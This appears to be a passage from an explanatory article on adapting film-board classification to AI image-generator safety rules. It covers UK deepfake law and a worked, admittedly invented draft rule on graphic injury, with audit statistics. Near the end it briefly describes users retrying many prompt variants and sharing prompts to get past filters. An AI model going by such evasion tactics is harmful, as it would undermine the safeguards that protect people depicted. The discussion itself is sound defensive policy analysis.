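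Auditing pornography websites would be harder than auditing Netflix. Suppose a site has a million videos and the BBFC would reject one in a thousand. An auditor who watched 500 at random would have about a 61% chance of missing all 1,000 of the videos the BBFC would reject. Random checks could show whether a site was full of banned material, but they couldn't reliably show whether it had removed all of it. A site that lets users generate new videos would be harder still to audit, because the auditor would need to test what the generator can produce as well as what people have already made.

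The BBFC's rule on consent also wasn't written for generated images. Whether consent is "apparent" depends on how the scene looks, and a deepfake can show a smiling, willing participant with the face of someone who never agreed to appear. An auditor who applied the disc standard correctly could pass that image.

Other British laws deal with generated images more directly. It is illegal to share an intimate image of someone without their consent, including pictures that only "appear to show" the person. The law also covers images of someone wearing only underwear, a much lower threshold than pornography. A newer offence, passed in 2025, covers creating or requesting such images. DIGIT noted in January 2026 that it still wasn't in force, and the government brought it into force the following month.

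These offences treat what a picture shows and whether the person consented as separate questions, and a drafter can copy that division. A checker can judge whether a picture appears to show a real person in an intimate state, and can apply a default for consent because the picture can't show it.

Realism has a similar role in Britain's law against possessing extreme pornography, which applies if a reasonable person would think the people in the image were real. A photorealistic generated picture can therefore be illegal although nobody posed for it. Parliament prohibited sexual images of children much more broadly. The law covers realistic fakes and, through a separate offence, drawings, so the prohibition is close to absolute, and realism affects which offence applies rather than whether one does.

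Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the Online Safety Act, says a generative AI service that can produce pornography must check its users' ages like any other pornography provider. In September 2026 it fined one provider £700,000 for not having age checks and another £30,000 for ignoring a request for information (Ofcom, 2026). Five days later it warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes (Ofcom, 2026).

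Ofcom's investigation of X began in January over Grok's pictures. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) reports that Ofcom found some people who hadn't verified their age could still see pornography on X, and that X then changed its systems. By October Ofcom was deciding whether X had met its duty to protect people in Britain from illegal content, which X couldn't settle by showing that the pictures were mild enough for an R-rated film.

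## A worked example: rewriting "no graphic violence" for an image generator

Suppose a developer's safety specification says "no graphic violence", and the developer wants people and AI judges to apply it the same way. The developer can use the boards' methods to turn that phrase into a more usable rule. The draft rule below is an illustration that no company uses and nobody has tested, and another drafter could reasonably set the limits elsewhere.

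The original phrase leaves at least five kinds of request undecided:

- A surgical diagram shows an opened abdomen, but nobody has attacked the patient.
- A realistic picture of a First World War casualty is gory but may belong in a history lesson.
- A horror poster is gory because its audience wants it to be.
- A cartoon cat flattened by an anvil has suffered extreme violence without losing a drop of blood.
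- A photograph of a real politician, edited to add a head wound, could mislead or humiliate even if the wound is small.

### Naming the element

"Violence" is an awkward element for a still picture because it often depends on what happened earlier. A man with a bloody face may have been in a fight or fallen off a horse. The BBFC's guide to violence notes that gore from a medical procedure may get a lower rating than gore from a violent act. A film usually shows where a wound came from, but a single picture often doesn't. The draft therefore covers injuries instead:

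> This rule covers visible injury to a person or animal, including blood, whatever the cause.

This may also be easier for AI judges. With Wang and colleagues' method, their largest judge was 100% accurate on a rule against visible internal organs but only 87.5% accurate on a rule about deaths from gunfire, explosions or stabbing. Each rule was tested on its own set of pictures, so the comparison is weak evidence.

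The narrower element leaves out threats, cruelty and bloodless shootings, which need rules of their own.

### Three levels of impact

"Strong" means different things in different countries, so the draft uses numbers:

| Level | What the picture shows |
|---|---|
| **1** | Bruises, scratches, bandages, or blood on up to a tenth of the visible body, but no gaping wound |
| **2** | A gaping wound, or more blood than Level 1 allows |
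| **3** | Exposed muscle, bone or organs, or a severed or missing body part |

Realism and detail can change the level:

> Lower the level by one if nobody could mistake the picture for a photograph, or if enlarging the wound shows no detail inside it. Never lower it by more than one.

Film boards consider how close the camera is to an injury, and cinema audiences can't zoom in any further. But a user of an image generator can ask for a sharp, wide view of a battlefield and crop it to one wound. The draft rule is therefore based on how much detail the picture contains, not on how far away a wounded soldier appears.

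The levels then determine who can have what:

> Any user can have Level 1. Adults can also have Level 2. A listed context raises either limit by one level.

### Which context counts

Under the Australian Government's guidelines, raters must consider whether a film has a medical, legal or scientific character and who is likely to see it. They can use the finished film and a known distributor to decide, whereas an image generator may have only one sentence from a user. OpenAI acknowledges that its assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation", including what the user intends to do with the result.

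The draft lists each possible context with the evidence a generator could have for it:

| Context | Evidence | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| **Medical or scientific teaching** | Anatomical labels, a cutaway view or an operating theatre in the picture | Yes |
| **History** | Clothing, equipment and setting from a named event at least 25 years ago | Yes |
| **Approved professional use** | An account whose purpose the developer has checked, such as a medical publisher's | Yes |
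| **Horror or other fiction** | The request or the picture's style | No, because almost any gory request could qualify |
| **A purpose stated by the user** | The user's word | Not by itself |

The medical and historical exceptions are hard to abuse because invoking them changes the picture. Someone who falsely claims to want a history illustration will still get one. Adding "for a textbook" to a request doesn't qualify it for an exception, because the phrase may change nothing in the picture.

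The 25-year limit is arbitrary. It stops the history exception from covering the goriest realistic pictures of current wars, which people could pass off as news, but it will be too strict for a teacher discussing a recent conflict. Milder fakes can mislead people too, so the developer also needs a rule on deception.

Wang and colleagues' rule against visible organs has no such exceptions, so read literally it prohibits a surgical diagram. Their test couldn't reveal this problem because the prompts for permitted pictures described a muscular arm and skeletons without organs.

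### Prohibitions and missing information

Some pictures stay forbidden in any context:

> Never produce:
>
> - a sexualised picture of an injured person who is, or appears to be, under 18
> - an injury to an identifiable real person, unless the service has confirmed that person's consent or the person died at least 25 years ago
> - an injury combined with words or symbols that praise a real attack

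Checkers also need instructions for doubtful cases:

> Apply a listed context only if there is clear evidence of it. If two levels seem equally likely, choose the lower for an adult user and the higher for a user under 18. If a person in a sexualised picture might be under 18, refuse.

The prompt check should refuse a request only if every image that fits it would break the rule, and leave the rest to the image check.

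Film boards rate a finished work, but users can keep editing a generated picture. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) advertises more reliable editing over several rounds. A user could start with an unhurt soldier and make the picture more violent in small steps by typing "more" after each change. The word itself is harmless, so the checker has to apply the rule to every new picture. According to its September 2026 system card, OpenAI already checks uploaded pictures and edit requests together, and also checks the result.

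### Examples on either side of each line

The BBFC's guide to violence explains why two bloody, darkly comic films got different ratings. *The Suicide Squad* has beheadings and bodies torn apart, but its fantasy setting and anarchic humour kept it at 15. *Once Upon a Time… in Hollywood* got an 18 because one of its heroes slams a woman's head against walls and furniture until much of her face caves in.

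The reasons are useful, but the films differ in so many ways that a reader can't tell how much each difference mattered. A developer can make pairs of pictures that differ in only one:

| What changes | Lower level, or allowed | Higher level, or refused |
|---|---|---|
| **Gaping wound** | A boxer with a bloody nose | The same boxer with a gaping cut above one eye |
| **Exposed bone** | A hiker with a deep cut in her shin | The same cut with bone showing |
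| **Detail** | A severed arm that stays a blur when enlarged | The same arm in sharp detail |
| **Realism** | A severed head on a painted horror poster | The same poster made to look like a photograph |
| **History** | A close-up of a soldier's stump in a 1916 trench | The same close-up in a present-day street |
| **Real person** | An invented mayor with a black eye | A real mayor with a black eye |

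OpenAI's Model Spec uses similar pairs, in which one answer follows a principle and the other breaks it. For example, a model asked for a tobacco company's business plan should write it without first asking the user to justify the company ethically. OpenAI tries to keep irrelevant complications out of these examples.

Under the draft, an adult could get the surgical diagram, the First World War casualty, the painted horror poster and the cartoon cat. The generator would refuse a photographic poster of a severed head and the edited picture of the politician.

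A 15-year-old could get the cat and the diagram, but not a detailed close-up of the soldier's stump. This is stricter than the BBFC's guide, which allows even the strongest gory images in a 15-rated work if a context such as war or medical detail justifies them.

### Testing each clause

OpenAI wants any two readers of the Model Spec to agree, apart from some marginal cases, on whether an answer follows its rules. A developer can measure this for the draft. Two people who didn't write it label 200 borderline pictures separately, answering a question about each clause instead of just choosing "allow" or "refuse". The results might look like these invented ones:

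| Question | Both yes | Both no | They disagree | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Is there a gaping wound?** | 90 | 84 | 26 | 87% | 0.74 |
| **Is there exposed muscle, bone or organs, or a severed or missing part?** | 60 | 126 | 14 | 93% | 0.84 |
| **Does enlarging the wound show detail inside it?** | 70 | 66 | 64 | 68% | 0.36 |
| **Is the injured person identifiable and real?** | 4 | 184 | 12 | 94% | 0.37 |

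No kappa is automatically good enough, but 0.8 is a demanding but realistic target, since coders who looked for violent sequences in films reached 0.80 on a similar measure. The question about gaping wounds scores a little below that, and a few more paired examples might fix it.

The last two questions have almost the same kappa but different problems. The raters disagree about "detail" in nearly a third of the pictures, so the word is too vague. The drafter could replace it with "a visible bone edge or separate layers of tissue".

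The raters rarely disagree about real people, but they also rarely see pictures of them, so the developer should test more of these pictures before blaming the wording. The clause does have a fault, because nobody can recognise every mayor. It would work better if checkers treated a person as real whenever the user had named them or uploaded their photograph. Checkers could apply this rule without recognising anyone, although it would miss an unnamed lookalike.

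The developer should test the new wording on new pictures, since the raters may remember the old ones. Small improvements may be due to chance, because with 200 pictures, a measured kappa of 0.36 is consistent with a true value between about 0.23 and 0.49.

### What each kind of error costs

Since an image generator usually has to either show a picture or refuse it, the developer must decide how bad each mistake is.

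If producing a forbidden picture is *k* times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the generator should refuse when the chance of a violation exceeds 1 / (1 + *k*). When an adult requests gore involving an invented person, the two mistakes seem about equally bad, so the threshold is 50%. If wrongly showing an injury to a real person is 99 times as bad as wrongly refusing to show it, the threshold is 1%.

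Even an accurate check can do more harm than good when violations are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million requests would produce a forbidden picture, and the check catches 95% of them but wrongly refuses 1% of the other requests. It stops 950 forbidden pictures and refuses 9,990 harmless requests. The check is therefore worth running only if a forbidden picture is more than about 10.5 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. With these error rates, it would be worthwhile for pictures of injuries to real people but not for gore that adults request.

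The choice of *k* also involves a conflict of interest. The BBFC doesn't sell the films it rates, whereas a developer may lose customers if its image generator refuses too much. Fear of a scandal may also lead the developer to make it refuse too much. OpenAI says it trains its models to benefit users, not to maximise revenue, but its own staff approve the Model Spec, which lists "maintain OpenAI's license to operate" as a goal. A better rule can't remove this conflict, but a developer can publish its values of *k* so that outsiders can see, for instance, how little weight it gives to the people in the pictures.

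### How many images to audit

The BBFC classified a record 1,315 cinema films in 2025. People make 4 billion images with OpenAI's systems each week. Checking them all at five seconds each would take about 139,000 full-time reviewers, so developers have to rely on samples.

If 1% of the pictures users receive break the rule, the chance of finding none in a random 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A developer who checks 300 and finds no errors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%. For larger samples with no errors, the upper limit is about three divided by the number checked:

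| Random images checked | Errors found | True rate probably below | Possible errors in 4 billion images |
|---|---|---|---|
| **300** | 0 | 1% | 40 million |
| **300** | 3 | 2.6% | 104 million |
| **3,000** | 0 | 0.1% | 4 million |
| **3 million** | 0 | 0.0001% | 4,000 |

These limits assume that the auditors notice every error. If they miss half, a clean sample of 300 shows only that the rate is probably below 2%. The developer also needs a sample of refused requests, because wrongful refusals don't appear among the pictures that reached users.

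Random sampling is a poor way to find rare, severe errors, such as a sexualised picture of an injured child. Showing that they occur less than once in a million images would take one person about two years, even if there were none to find. The developer needs targeted checks that use prompts designed to produce these pictures.

Developers need to report the results of targeted checks separately from those of random checks. If a developer finds no errors in 300 random pictures and ten in 500 targeted ones, the combined error rate of 1.25% describes neither ordinary use nor deliberate attacks. OpenAI says the results of its targeted test don't represent ordinary traffic.

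Targeted samples can also be too small. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that 0.00% of its extremism prompts got an unsafe image past the new models' safeguards. The published percentages are consistent with a test of only 39 prompts. If the test was that small, the true rate for similar prompts could be as high as 7%.

Some users of image generators try many versions of a prompt to see which one gets through, which film distributors don't do with scenes. In the same test, 0.64% of violence and gore prompts produced an unsafe image with Sunburst, the slower and more precise of the two new models, and 1.93% did with Flare, the faster one. If each attempt independently had the same chance of producing an unsafe image, a user who made 100 attempts would have a 47% chance of getting at least one with Sunburst and an 86% chance with Flare.

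Real users may do better because they learn from each refusal. They can also pass on what works, since OpenAI now lets people share an image with its prompt. A developer should therefore count blocked attempts by account and investigate accounts with many.

### Turning appeals into precedents

OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a written constitution, which can't cover every case and needs rulings to settle the difficult ones. An appeal process could supply such rulings for the draft.

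Each refusal would show the clause it was based on and a button to dispute the decision. If a generator wrongly refused 28 million requests a week and users disputed 1% of those refusals, that would be 280,000 disputes a week, too many for people to review. A second AI judge could recheck all of them, while people reviewed a random sample of, say, 500.

People who appear in pictures without their consent should be able to complain even if they have never used the service, and a person should review each of these complaints. Reviewers would also need a random sample of allowed pictures, because users seldom dispute those.

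Two reviewers would decide each sampled case separately, without seeing the original decision. If they disagreed, a third would decide, and the developer would record the disagreement under the relevant clause. Some reviewers should come from outside the company, so that the staff who sell the product don't make the final decisions about its limits.

One appeal might come from an amputee who asked for a picture of a runner with a prosthetic leg. An AI judge applying the draft literally would call it Level 3, because the runner has a "missing body part", and refuse. The reviewers would overturn the refusal and publish an entry like this:

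> On 12 January 2027, a photorealistic picture of a runner with a prosthetic leg was allowed at Level 1 under rule version 1.0. The stump has healed, so the picture shows no injury. An unhealed stump would be Level 3. This decision settles only the level.

The checkers would then have to follow the decision in similar cases, because optional precedents helped little in experiments with online moderation. At the next revision, the drafter would change the clause to "a severed body part or an unhealed stump" and retire the precedent, because the rule would then cover the case.
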